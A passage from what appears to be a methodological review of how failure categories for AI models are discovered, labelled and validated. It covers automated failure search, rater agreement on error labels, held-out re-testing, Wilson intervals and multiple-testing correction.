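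About 9% of MultiMon's prompts were invalid because the two captions would describe the same pictures, as with "a nice house" and "a lovely house". These prompts can't explain the gap, because even if the generators had failed on all of them, the failure rate on the rest would still be about 78%.

The baseline shows that the generators don't fail on just any captions GPT-4 writes, but the captions in the baseline pairs may have been easier to tell apart. One pair contrasted a woman painting a landscape with a landscape painting on a wall, while MultiMon's pairs often differ by a single word. Some of the gap could therefore come from how similar the captions were, regardless of category. A closer comparison would use baseline pairs that also differ by one word, but in a way that no category describes.

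### ProbeLLM: new topics and variations

AdaTest and AdaVision need a person to steer the search, and MultiMon relies on a shortcut specific to embeddings. ProbeLLM searches for a language model's failures automatically. It starts with benchmark questions and adds new ones in a tree, each branching off an earlier one. GPT-5.2 writes most of the new questions in one of two ways. For a *macro* step, it is given typical examples of the questions so far and has to write one on a different topic. For a *micro* step, it keeps the topic of an existing question and changes details such as names or numbers.

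ProbeLLM decides where to branch next by scoring each question:

score = failure rate of its follow-up questions + β × √(ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to the question)

The first term favors questions whose follow-ups the target model has often failed, and the second favors questions with few follow-ups so far. The constant β sets how much weight the second term gets. Suppose β is 1 and question A has had ten follow-ups, six of them failures, while question B has had two, one of them a failure. With 12 visits to their shared parent, A scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and B scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search follows up on B. If the target model gets the next two follow-ups to B right, B falls to 1.06 while A rises to 1.11, and the search returns to A. ProbeLLM uses the same kind of score to choose between macro and micro steps.

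The writer can run Python code and search the web, both to compose a question and to find or check its reference answer. A judge model then compares the target model's answer with the reference. Huang and colleagues had five annotators check a sample of the reference answers and the judge's verdicts. The annotators accepted 93.6% of the reference answers as correct and agreed with every verdict.

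Once ProbeLLM has clustered the failures by question and mistake, a language model describes each cluster. For larger clusters, it reads roughly three failures from the center and some from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. The central failures show the usual mistake, and the pairs show its limits. In a leap-day cluster, for example, a failure on "25 February to 3 March 2028" might be paired with a success on the same dates in 2027. Only the leap year differs, so the description is less likely to be about February or short intervals in general. Earlier methods also compared failures with successes, but across whole datasets rather than between nearly identical questions.

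#### Does ProbeLLM test its categories?

It doesn't test the finished descriptions on new questions. Five human annotators picked out a failure that didn't belong to a cluster 93.3% of the time. They also gave the descriptions average scores between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for being faithful to the evidence, specific and useful for diagnosis. These are good results, but a description such as "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" would probably have scored well too, since it can fit the failures it came from and still be a poor guide to new ones.

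Huang and colleagues also argue mathematically that micro steps will confirm a real failure mode. If each variation on a failed question fails with probability at least p, the chance of at least one more failure in n tries is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n. This bound is correct, but one more failure is very weak confirmation, because a model that gets 10% of all questions wrong has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 unrelated questions.

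Many of ProbeLLM's descriptions could be tested properly. For example, one describes database design tasks in which the target model stores the same information in two places. Someone could use this description to write 50 new design tasks, and a checker could count how many answers repeat the mistake. ProbeAgent already runs this kind of test on agents' errors.

The failure rates during ProbeLLM's search can't replace such a test, because they depend on which model writes the questions. Averaged over four benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. On programming questions, the figures were 20% and 71%. Llama is the weaker model, so some of the extra failures may come from faulty questions.

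### Searching for failures in meeting assistants

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap between finding failures and testing categories. It studies assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts and looks for grounding failures, which are answers that the transcript doesn't support or that leave out something important.

A planning model chooses what kind of thinking the next questions should require, such as remembering who made a point or putting events in order. Another model reads the transcript and writes the questions, and a filter removes any that are unnatural or can't be answered from the transcript. The assistant replies, and a judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either measure counts as a finding. The judge receives only the transcript, question and reply,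 so the planner's prediction of a failure can't lower the score. The planner uses the scores to plan the next ten questions.

With this feedback, 7.1% of the questions led to findings, compared with 2.9% when the system chose the kinds of thinking at random. The assistant, transcripts and judge were the same in both conditions, so the figures depend on how the system chose the kinds of thinking as well as on the assistant's tendency to make errors. The two versions found about the same number of failures in the first round, and the gap widened later, once the planner had earlier results to use.

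The search produced 1,049 findings across 20 transcripts and three assistant models. A language model sorted them into eight categories. The largest were confident restatements of vague remarks (27.3%), unsupported numbers or claims of completeness (16.9%), and statements attributed to the wrong speaker (16.0%). Some findings are probably the judge's mistakes. In a validation set made up largely of deliberately weakened answers, 85% of the failures the judge flagged were real. That share falls when real failures are rarer, as they were in the search.

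Khairy and colleagues didn't write new questions from the eight categories. Doing so would be difficult for most categories because they are defined by the assistant's output. "False temporal precedence", in which the assistant gets the order of events wrong, is an exception because it suggests an obvious kind of question. Someone could use new transcripts to write 50 questions about who raised a point first, then compare the answers with those to 50 questions about who raised a point at all.

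The planner's records may be a better starting point for predicting failures than the final categories, because they track results by kind of thinking, which is a property of the question, and include questions the assistant answered well.

### Why a success rate is not an error rate

Users are affected by how often the target model fails on a category's inputs as they come up in practice. A success rate can be much higher than this error rate, partly because the writer is often trying to cause failures. MultiMon prompts the writer for captions that a model with the stated weakness might confuse, and tells the writer that its performance will be evaluated. The remedy is to give instructions that contain only the membership rule. For the leap-day category, they could be "Write 50 questions that ask for the number of days between two dates, with 29 February between them." The instructions shouldn't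 mention a model, a mistake or difficulty, and every valid question should count, whether or not the model gets it right.

Even with neutral instructions, writers tend to produce typical cases. Most of the 50 leap-day questions would probably cover intervals from late February to early March, and few would involve a two-year lease. AdaVision's test has a similar problem, because the pictures closest to a topic's name are likely to be typical. This bias can raise or lower the success rate, depending on whether the model fails more often on unusual cases. The researcher can reduce the bias by choosing a range of interval lengths, years and wordings in advance and dividing the questions among several writers.

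Invalid questions also distort the failure rate. "How many days are there from 4 to 9 May?" has two defensible answers, depending on whether both ends count, so a correct reply can be marked as a failure. If 6.4% of reference answers are wrong, roughly the share that ProbeLLM's annotators didn't accept, they could add up to six percentage points to the failure rate. That matters little for a model that fails half the time, but the strongest assistant in the meeting study had findings on only 5.2% of questions, and wrong reference answers could easily account for all of those.

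The remedy is to check the answers independently of the writer, for example with a date calculator. This should happen before anyone sees the target model's answers, or people may examine surprising failures more closely than expected ones. Where validity is a matter of judgment, it also depends on who writes the inputs. In AdaTest's study of political statements, outside raters accepted participants' tests about twice as often when they wrote from their own political position as when they imitated the other side.

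Adaptive search adds a further bias because it asks more questions where the model is weak. In the running example, the model gets 20% of all date questions wrong: 60% of those that cross a leap day and about 7% of the others. If 80% of a search's questions crossed a leap day, it would report a failure rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 7%, or about 49%. That is more than twice the actual rate, even if every failure is real. The search should therefore end before the test begins. The researcher then finalizes the description and has a writer produce a new set of questions all at once, with no feedback from the target model.

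The new set also needs a *matched control set*, which the same writer produces on the same subject and in the same format but without the description. Suppose the writer produces three sets of 50 date questions, and a checker removes the invalid ones.

| Instructions | Valid questions | Wrong answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a leap day and try to make the model fail | 44 | 34 | 77% |
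| Cross a leap day | 47 | 28 | 60% |
| Ask for the days between two dates (control) | 48 | 5 | 10% |

The drop from 77% to 60% is the effect of asking for failures. The gap between 60% and 10% is the best estimate of what the description adds, because any quirks in the writer's style should affect both sets about equally. The plain object names in AdaVision's test and the baseline in MultiMon's served the same purpose, although MultiMon's baseline was less closely matched.

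The 60% rate is still for questions that a writer made up. Only real users' questions can show how often the weakness comes up in use and how often the model then fails.

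## Do independent raters put the same error in the same category?

A category's error rate can be measured only if it is clear which cases belong to the category. Suppose a model gets 20% of a benchmark's questions wrong, and two people apply the category "multi-step word problems". The first counts problems with at least four steps and finds 100, of which the model got 40 wrong. The second counts problems with at least two steps and finds 250, including the same 100, of which the model got 50 wrong. The first would warn users about a 40% error rate, while the second would report 20%, the same as the model's average, and see no weakness. Testing the model on new inputs can't resolve this disagreement, because the two people would also disagree about which new inputs to count.

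Raters can agree on a category that doesn't predict new failures. For example, any two people could agree on which questions have an odd number of letters, but they would learn nothing about errors from this.

Input-defined categories can avoid disagreement between raters if the membership rule is precise enough. For example, a short program can decide whether an interval includes 29 February. Most published measurements of agreement concern output-defined categories, where someone has to work out what went wrong in an answer. Raters of these categories disagree about how often a kind of mistake occurs, and a prediction about that mistake requires an agreed frequency.

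### One category under test

Beesetty's study of failure labels began as an ordinary comparison of models. Twelve models answered school mathematics problems in eleven languages, which produced 2,316 graded records and 1,546 failures. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question with its reference answer and the model's response. It looked for three kinds of failure and quoted its evidence for each one it found:

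- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that affects the rest of the solution.
- **Format Instability:** the response breaks a required output format. Only a few of the problems had such a requirement.

Beesetty reported that collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models, but withdrew the claim after finding that it depended on how the program had assigned the labels.

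A baker makes 12 loaves an hour for three hours and then 8 an hour for two hours, 52 in all. A model's solution identifies the change of rate and correctly gets 36 loaves for the first three hours, but then adds 24 for the last two, for a total of 60. This error fits both Collapse, because the solution identifies the change of rate and then drops it, and Drift, because the early steps are right and a later one is wrong. Beesetty's program gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Here is how that procedure labels ten invented errors.

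| Evidence found | Errors | Label if Collapse is tested first | Label if Drift is tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 3 | Collapse | Collapse |
| Collapse and Drift | 5 | Collapse | Drift |
| Drift only | 1 | Drift | Drift |
| Neither | 1 | Other | Other |

Collapse gets eight of the ten errors in one order and three in the other, although the answers and the evidence are the same.

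In the real data, 50.1% of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. Beesetty ran the tests in all six possible orders, and Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4%, which counts only failures with no evidence of another category, to 76.4%, which counts every failure with any evidence of Collapse. Swapping Collapse and Drift made Drift the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Either percentage could be worth reporting, but readers need to know the order of the tests to interpret it.

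The overlap also varied between models, from 10.9% of failures for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.3% for the weakest model, so the order of the tests affects some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 5's figure may be low because more of its mistakes fit only one category, or because the judge model treated its own answers differently.

### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

Native speakers of the eleven languages then judged 179 of the responses. In 97.8% of cases, they agreed with the judge model on whether the answer was correct (kappa = 0.932). For the 142 responses they considered wrong, they also judged whether Collapse had occurred.

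| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge model: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

The judge model and the native speakers agreed on 72 of the 142 responses, or 50.7%. The judge model found Collapse in 66.2% of the responses and the native speakers in 36.6%, so chance alone would produce 45.7% agreement, which is why kappa is only 0.093.

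To check whether this low result meant that the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 responses. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups agreed at 0.659, while neither agreed with the judge model above 0.094. Counting every unclear response as Collapse would lower the agreement between people to 0.467, which is still far above 0.094. So people could apply the category fairly consistently, and the judge model was the outlier. However, both groups had read the same worked example, which may have led them to the same narrow interpretation.

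A second judge model would have been a poor substitute for the second group of people, because two models given the same flawed prompt can make the same mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original prompt, agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.333 but with the two human rounds at only 0.064 and 0.090.

### How much depends on the instructions

With the human raters' instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the second human round at 0.636 instead of 0.147, measured on the 106 responses for which all the raters gave a definite label. It agreed with its own earlier labels at only 0.197. The two sets of instructions differed in four ways:

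- The original definition included parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human one covered only noticing.
- The original prompt told the judge to look for evidence of every kind of failure, which may encourage it to find some. People answered a single yes-or-no question.
- People had an example to follow.
- The original prompt told the judge to grade against the reference answer.

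The experiment changed all four at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

Definitions have a similar effect on labels in social science. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing published definitions of concepts such as terrorism and hate speech. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Rewording a definition without changing its rules changed between 1.4% and 22.2%, always fewer than switching definitions did for the same concept and model. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found the effect of wording specifically in labels that require interpretation, and deciding why an answer is wrong usually requires it.

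Raters can disagree even when they get identical instructions. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three judge models received the same prompts, and their kappa averaged 0.118.

Changing the labeling instructions partway through a study can even reverse a comparison. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studies teams of agents that debate a question over several rounds. The researchers labeled successful and failed debates with different prompts, and the prompt for successful debates also picked up minor issues, such as weak reasoning that no agent challenged. They found communication errors in 34.6% of successful debates but only 18.4% of failed ones. Because the prompts differed, they interpret only large differences, such as agents keeping a wrong interpretation of the problem after a correction in 60% of failed debates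 and 8% of successful ones.

### Faulty questions that look like model failures

In Beesetty's sample, the judge model used the Collapse label 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers. Much of the excess came from the Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem about puppies. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", and the reference answer is that 801 of 900 puppies, or 89%, have spots. The translations don't say that these puppies have spots, so the answer to the question as written is 99 out of 900, or 11%. None of the twelve models gave the reference answer in either language.

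The judge model, which was given the reference answer, attributed the errors to the models losing track of the spots. It recorded Collapse in 27 of 32 Bengali and Chinese responses, while human raters recorded it in 4 in one round and 8 in the other. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention spots.

Without this problem, the judge model used the label only 1.17 times as often as the native speakers, but kappa was still 0.180. The two raters used the label a similar number of times but on different responses, so similar totals don't prove that raters agree.

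Beesetty also compared the numbers in each translation with those in the original and found a Chinese question that was missing one. The original had eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes, but in the Chinese version every apartment was vacant, which raised the total from 40 to 500. This check missed the error in the question about puppies because the translation kept the number 13.

Anyone building categories should first remove correct answers that the grader marked wrong and cases where the question or reference answer is defective. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates these two groups from real model errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, two widely used benchmarks, unchanged in later benchmarks built from them. A category that reappears on a second benchmark may therefore only reflect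 the same bad questions.

### Beesetty's four checks

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. Reverse the order of the tests and see whether the most common category changes.
2. Report how many errors carry evidence for more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases.
4. If the judge model uses a label more often than people do, find the questions responsible before reporting the difference as a rate.

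The third check can mislead if it is run on only some of the languages. When results were in for only six, the judge model and the native speakers found Collapse at almost the same rate, 62.1% and 58.6%. The models did best in those six languages, and the large differences appeared only in the later ones.

The exact kappas may not apply to other taxonomies. The problems came from only eight templates filled in with different numbers, and the human raters judged a single category. Each language had one reviewer per round, so a strict reviewer can't be distinguished from a difficult language. The models were a convenience sample in which size, training and type of access varied together. The effect of test order doesn't depend on these limitations, because it can arise wherever categories overlap and each error gets only one label.

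### Broad and fine labels in other studies

Other researchers also found that raters agree more on whether an answer is wrong than on why. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of native speakers grade models' answers to riddles. The raters' kappa was 0.80 for whether an answer was correct but 0.31 for which of 13 types it belonged to, or 0.41 with partial credit for similar types. Raters had trouble telling a "hallucinated" answer from one that named the wrong thing of the right kind. Judge models showed the same drop. The paper uses the types only descriptively.

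Annotators also seem to agree more on where a mistake happened than on what type it was. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators identified the step where an agent's run went wrong. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.67 on another with longer runs. On the benchmark with longer runs, their kappa for the error's category was only 0.38. *ATBench* (2026) compared annotators' labels for unsafe agent runs with the final labels. The labels matched 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk and on the resulting harm, but 67.3% on the failure mode.

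The study of debating agents compares broad and fine versions of one taxonomy. Three people labeled 200 failed debates. Their agreement, measured as the number of labels raters shared divided by the number that either had used, was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the finer ones. Judge models that read a whole debate and assigned labels directly did much worse on the fine labels, which often require tracking whether a later message repaired an earlier mistake. A procedure that first extracted evidence from each debate came much closer to the human labels, but it also did better on broad categories than on fine ones.

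Some disagreement is expected. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul, which found that agreement depends on the number of categories and on how intensively raters are trained. Merging categories is an easy way to raise agreement, but it can make them too broad to distinguish one failure from another. In the debate study, the category "failure to recover from a mistake" applied to 94.9% of all failed debates.

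#### Where agreement is high

The favorable results mostly come from simpler decisions or careful preparation. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters answered yes or no to whether a response showed one named violation. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and a judge model. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a judge model and one of the researchers sorted 50 failures into incoherent answers, failures to retrieve information, and "other", with a kappa of 0.633. Kappa rose to 0.851 on the 40 cases that neither had labeled "other", but this subset excludes many of the unclear cases.

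Raters can also agree well on larger taxonomies. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) notes that MAST's annotators averaged a kappa of 0.88 after revising their definitions together, and that its judge model reached 0.77 against experts. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) studies agents that test computer security by attacking systems. Its annotators could give a failed run several root causes, and kappa averaged 0.71 across the causes.

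Other high figures are harder to interpret because of how the raters worked. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for failures of coding agents, but both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have raised their agreement. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), reviewers accepted or rejected ready-made failure labels and agreed 97.2% of the time. Since they accepted nearly everything, chance would produce about 94% agreement, and kappa was only 0.53. The reviewers also judged only whether each label was acceptable, so they might have accepted a different label for the same error too.

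Long lists of codes can inflate raw agreement in a similar way. Two annotators in *AlphaDiana* (2026) agreed 86.8% of the time when applying 17 error codes, but their kappa was 0.472. Most codes probably don't apply to most runs, so two people can agree often just by leaving the same codes blank.

### What several labels per error solve

The simplest way to remove the effect of test order is to let an error have more than one label. The bakery error would then count as both Collapse and Drift, and neither total would depend on which test came first. Allowing several labels wouldn't resolve disagreements between raters about what counts as Collapse.

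In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators separately labeled 536 failed runs by teams of web agents, marking every category that applied from a list of four categories adapted from MAST. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and decided on the final labels.

| Category | Fleiss' kappa | Share of failures with this final label |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a constraint of the task | 0.70 | 82% |
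| Repeats steps or stalls | 0.37 | 54% |
| Leaves a problem during the run unresolved | 0.72 | 54% |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | 0.69 | 87% |

Measuring agreement separately for each category shows which definition needs revision, but a single kappa for the whole taxonomy would hide this. Annotators agreed least on "Repeats steps or stalls" because they had to decide when a reasonable retry becomes pointless repetition.

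Annotators agreed less on the full set of labels than on most single categories. All three chose exactly the same set for only 52% of the failures (kappa = 0.574), while they agreed on the primary category for 86% (kappa = 0.622). The lower agreement applies to any analysis that uses combinations of labels, such as a search for runs that both stall and violate a constraint.

Multiple labels can also become so common that they stop distinguishing failures. Each failure had an average of 2.77 final labels out of a possible four, and two categories each covered more than four fifths of the runs. In the debate study, 78.6% of failed debates had both a recovery failure and a consensus failure, such as agreeing too early. This overlap makes it hard to tell whether a kind of question leads to one, the other or both.

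### Can a category be useful without high agreement?

One argument for tolerating disagreement is that a failure may have several valid explanations. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps that caused agent teams to fail, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept that they began by writing code. The paper keeps all the answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, which gives a developer a sensible order for investigating them.

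Categories can also guide repairs even if people sometimes disagree about them. Luan and colleagues built a program that checks for signs of their four categories during a run and gives advice at the first suspicious point. It repaired 20.15% of the failures with one attempt, compared with 3.7% when it gave advice at a random point. The categories were evidently good enough to help, but the comparison doesn't separate their value from the value of finding the right moment.

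Systematic disagreement between raters harms prediction more than random disagreement does. Suppose a careless rater puts 50 questions in the leap-day category, but only 25 of them cross a leap day. The model gets 60% of those 25 wrong and about 18% of the others, so the measured error rate is about 39%. That is well below the true 60% but still nearly twice the model's average, so the category would remain a useful warning. The judge model's mistakes on the puppy problem, by contrast, were all in the same direction, so a larger sample of Bengali and Chinese responses would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

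Disputed cases can also show where to draw a category's boundary. In the word-problem example, both raters put the 100 problems with at least four steps in the category, and the model got 40% of those wrong. They disagreed about the 150 problems with two or three steps, and the model got 10 of those wrong, or 7%. The stricter definition, which requires at least four steps, is therefore the better one to test on new inputs.

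## Does a category hold on inputs that played no part in finding it?

A clear definition makes a category testable, but only new inputs can show whether the model has the weakness it describes. Johnson and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind in a 2023 study. They used an image model, but the same steps would work with a language model.

### A test of 180 descriptions

The model had to detect everyday objects in photographs. Johnson and colleagues chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and put together 60 groups of photographs. Domino produced 20 of the groups, PlaneSpot produced another 20, and the last 20 were random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object.

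Fifteen students with some background in machine learning each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, each student looked at 20 photographs, wrote one description of where the model does badly, and marked the photographs that fit the description. The students wrote 180 descriptions in total, three for each group.

To find more photographs that fit each description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description, then went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 points below its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. The researchers left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 fitting photographs and tested the other 136.

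| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. People who saw random errors were still right about a third of the time, so reading errors without an algorithm has some use.

Descriptions that fit their group well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Among descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. People also described the same photographs differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the 40 groups from the two algorithms, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

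The share of correct descriptions depended on which photographs served as the comparison. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical pictures. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all photographs that contain some. Finding it in 60% of the photographs that fit a description would therefore count as a weakness compared with the 88%, but not compared with the 58%. When Johnson and colleagues used all photographs of the object as the comparison, only 37% of descriptions were correct. When they also changed the search to favor pictures that fit the description better than the object's name, the figure rose to 68%, probably because this search found harder pictures. Domino did best and random errors did worst every time, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

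The photographs also came from the test set that the algorithms had searched, so they weren't strictly fresh inputs. Johnson and colleagues don't report leaving out the ones that participants had already seen. The model had gotten many of those wrong, so including them would make the descriptions look more accurate than they were.

### Why a good fit can mislead

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is the same as in the earlier example of zebras photographed with people, where the algorithms can return the failing members of a group and leave out the rest. Even a description that fits every photograph shown may then be wrong about the whole group.

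A similar problem can arise with language models. *BehaviorBox* compares two language models by looking for kinds of text that one predicts better. It represents each word by its context and the probability each model gave it, and the two probabilities make up 70% of the input's total magnitude. Words can therefore end up in the same group partly because one model did better on them. The method then measures the gap between the models on up to 50 words per group, taken from the same text used to form the groups. The paper shows that the groups are useful largely by reading through them, but reading them can't show whether the gap would appear in other text that fits a group's description.

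### Re-testing patterns in language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with people describing a language model's errors. The closest counterpart is *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, from Google DeepMind. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in other models' behavior, then re-tested each pattern on 100 new queries. The patterns weren't limited to failures. One of the two text tasks was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and the other was to find out when a model answers without hedging words.

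None of the five search methods included a statistical test. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of claimed patterns that are false. The table shows averages per run on the text tasks.

| Search method | Patterns claimed | Patterns confirmed | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the target model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Send queries from a fixed list of topics | 6.0 | 1.3 | 70% |
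| Same, with several queries per topic | 7.5 | 2.2 | 63% |
| Adapt queries to look for edge cases | 7.5 | 3.1 | 45% |
| Adapt queries and keep a research log | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% |

The estimated false discovery rate differs from the share of unconfirmed patterns because it accounts for real patterns that 100 queries were too few to confirm and false patterns that passed by chance. The rate depended on which language model ran the search. On the recipe task, the method that looked for edge cases had a rate of 83% with a Gemini model, 75% with a GPT model and 8% with a Claude model.

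Madras and colleagues then let each method search with half of its queries and used the other half to test the patterns it found. When they also corrected for the number of patterns, the false discovery rate on text tasks fell to 2% or less for all five methods, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average across text and image tasks.

Their own method, DISCO, tests patterns during the search instead. It sends a batch of queries about one pattern, updates a running score for the evidence, and drops the pattern if the score falls. On text tasks, it confirmed 7.1 patterns per run with a false discovery rate below 1%. With the same number of queries, each of the five methods without testing found fewer real patterns. Early testing evidently keeps the search from using as many queries on patterns that aren't real.

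A language model wrote the queries to fit each pattern, and Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may not hold for prompts produced in another way. The same limit applies to a smaller test on actual failures in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (Fu, Heddaya and Tan, 2026). They tested ten descriptions of Llama 3.3 70B's weaknesses on 20 newly generated problems each, and for six of them the model scored at or above its 77% average. The weaknesses EvalTree identified were more reliable on held-out benchmark questions, though some did not hold there either.

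### How luck creates weak spots

A model can also look weak on a group by luck, even if the group includes every question that belongs in it. Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 questions into 50 groups of 20, and the model's true error rate is 20% in every group. The average group has four errors, but some have many more.

| Errors in a group of 20 | Chance for one group | Chance that at least one of 50 groups has this many |
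|---|---|---|
| 7 or more (35%) | 8.7% | 99% |
| 8 or more (40%) | 3.2% | 80% |
| 9 or more (45%) | 1.0% | 39% |
| 10 or more (50%) | 0.3% | 12% |

The analyst therefore has an 80% chance of finding a group whose observed error rate is at least twice the true rate, even though the true rate is the same for every group.

In a real benchmark, some groups with many errors probably reflect real weaknesses, and others have many errors by chance. If five of the 50 groups had a true error rate of 40%, a cutoff of eight errors would flag about three of them, along with one or two of the other 45. About a third of the flagged groups would be false alarms, and it would be impossible to tell which ones from the discovery set alone.

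Larger groups reduce this problem. With 100 questions per group, a group with a true error rate of 20% would reach an observed rate of 40% less than once in 100,000 tries. But size doesn't help if an algorithm has picked out the failing members, as in the zebra example.

### Re-testing the leap-day category

In the discovery set, the model got 30 of 50 leap-day questions wrong, an error rate of 60%. If the analyst collects 100 new leap-day questions from the same source and the model gets 35 wrong, the error rate on the new questions is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 45%.

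The category holds, because even the lower end of the interval is above the model's average of 20%. But the weakness is much smaller than it first looked. If leap-day questions still make up 5% of all questions and the average is unchanged, the category's coverage falls from 15% to about 9%.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the true rate were the same for both sets of questions, a difference of 25 points or more would occur less than 1% of the time. The first 50 questions may have included several versions of one hard question, or the reader may have defined the category to fit a run of failures.

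### A procedure for checking a category

1. *Fix the category.* Write down the description and the membership rule, including how to treat borderline cases.
2. *Draw fresh members.* Apply the rule to new inputs without looking at the target model's results. If there are more members than needed, choose among them at random, because the clearest examples may be unusually easy or hard.
3. *Choose a comparison.* Collect non-members that are about as difficult apart from the property that defines the category.
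4. *Count the errors.* Grade members and non-members in the same way, preferably without the grader knowing which is which.
5. *Correct for the number of categories* tested on these inputs.
6. *Report an interval* for the error rate and for the difference from the comparison.

Johnson and colleagues give a good example of the first step. Under their labeling guide, a picture had to show at least one person, and food either in someone's hand or in the giraffe's mouth, to match the description "a photo of people feeding a giraffe". Pictures of people standing next to a giraffe with no food didn't count.

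A category's definition can also change as someone reads examples, much like criteria drift. A researcher in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* asked for texts related to gender, found many that merely contained words like "she", and realized that the study needed texts about power imbalance. The change was sensible, but a revised category needs to be tested on another set of fresh inputs.

#### Choosing the comparison

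The comparison in the third step shows which property matters. For leap-day questions, the comparison set could be 100 questions whose date ranges cross the end of February in non-leap years. Suppose the model gets 12% of these wrong, compared with 35% of the leap-day questions. The difference is 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 34 points, so February alone can't explain the errors. If the model had got 35% wrong in both sets, the weakness would involve the end of February, or months in general, and the warning about leap days would be too narrow.

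The analyst can match questions for difficulty by their length, their subject or how often other models get them wrong. Matching on the target model's own results would remove the difference the test is supposed to measure.

#### Reporting an interval

Many people calculate a 95% interval as the error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that this interval is too narrow for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, it contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. If a model gets all three questions in a category wrong, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though the true error rate is still uncertain after three questions.

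They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With error rate p, n questions and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three errors in three questions, this formula gives an interval of 44% to 100%. It also gives the interval of 26% to 45% for the new leap-day questions.

Both kinds of interval assume the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same passage, or ten versions of one template, give less information than ten unrelated questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard adjustment for such clusters was also unreliable on small test sets, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

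### Testing several categories at once

Suppose an analyst tests five categories on 50 new inputs each, and the model's average error rate is 20%. Each category's p-value is the chance of seeing at least as many errors as the analyst observed in that category if its true error rate were also 20%.

| Category | Errors out of 50 | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time zones | 20 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
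| Unit conversion | 17 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| Percentages | 16 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| Roman numerals | 12 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Rounding | 9 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

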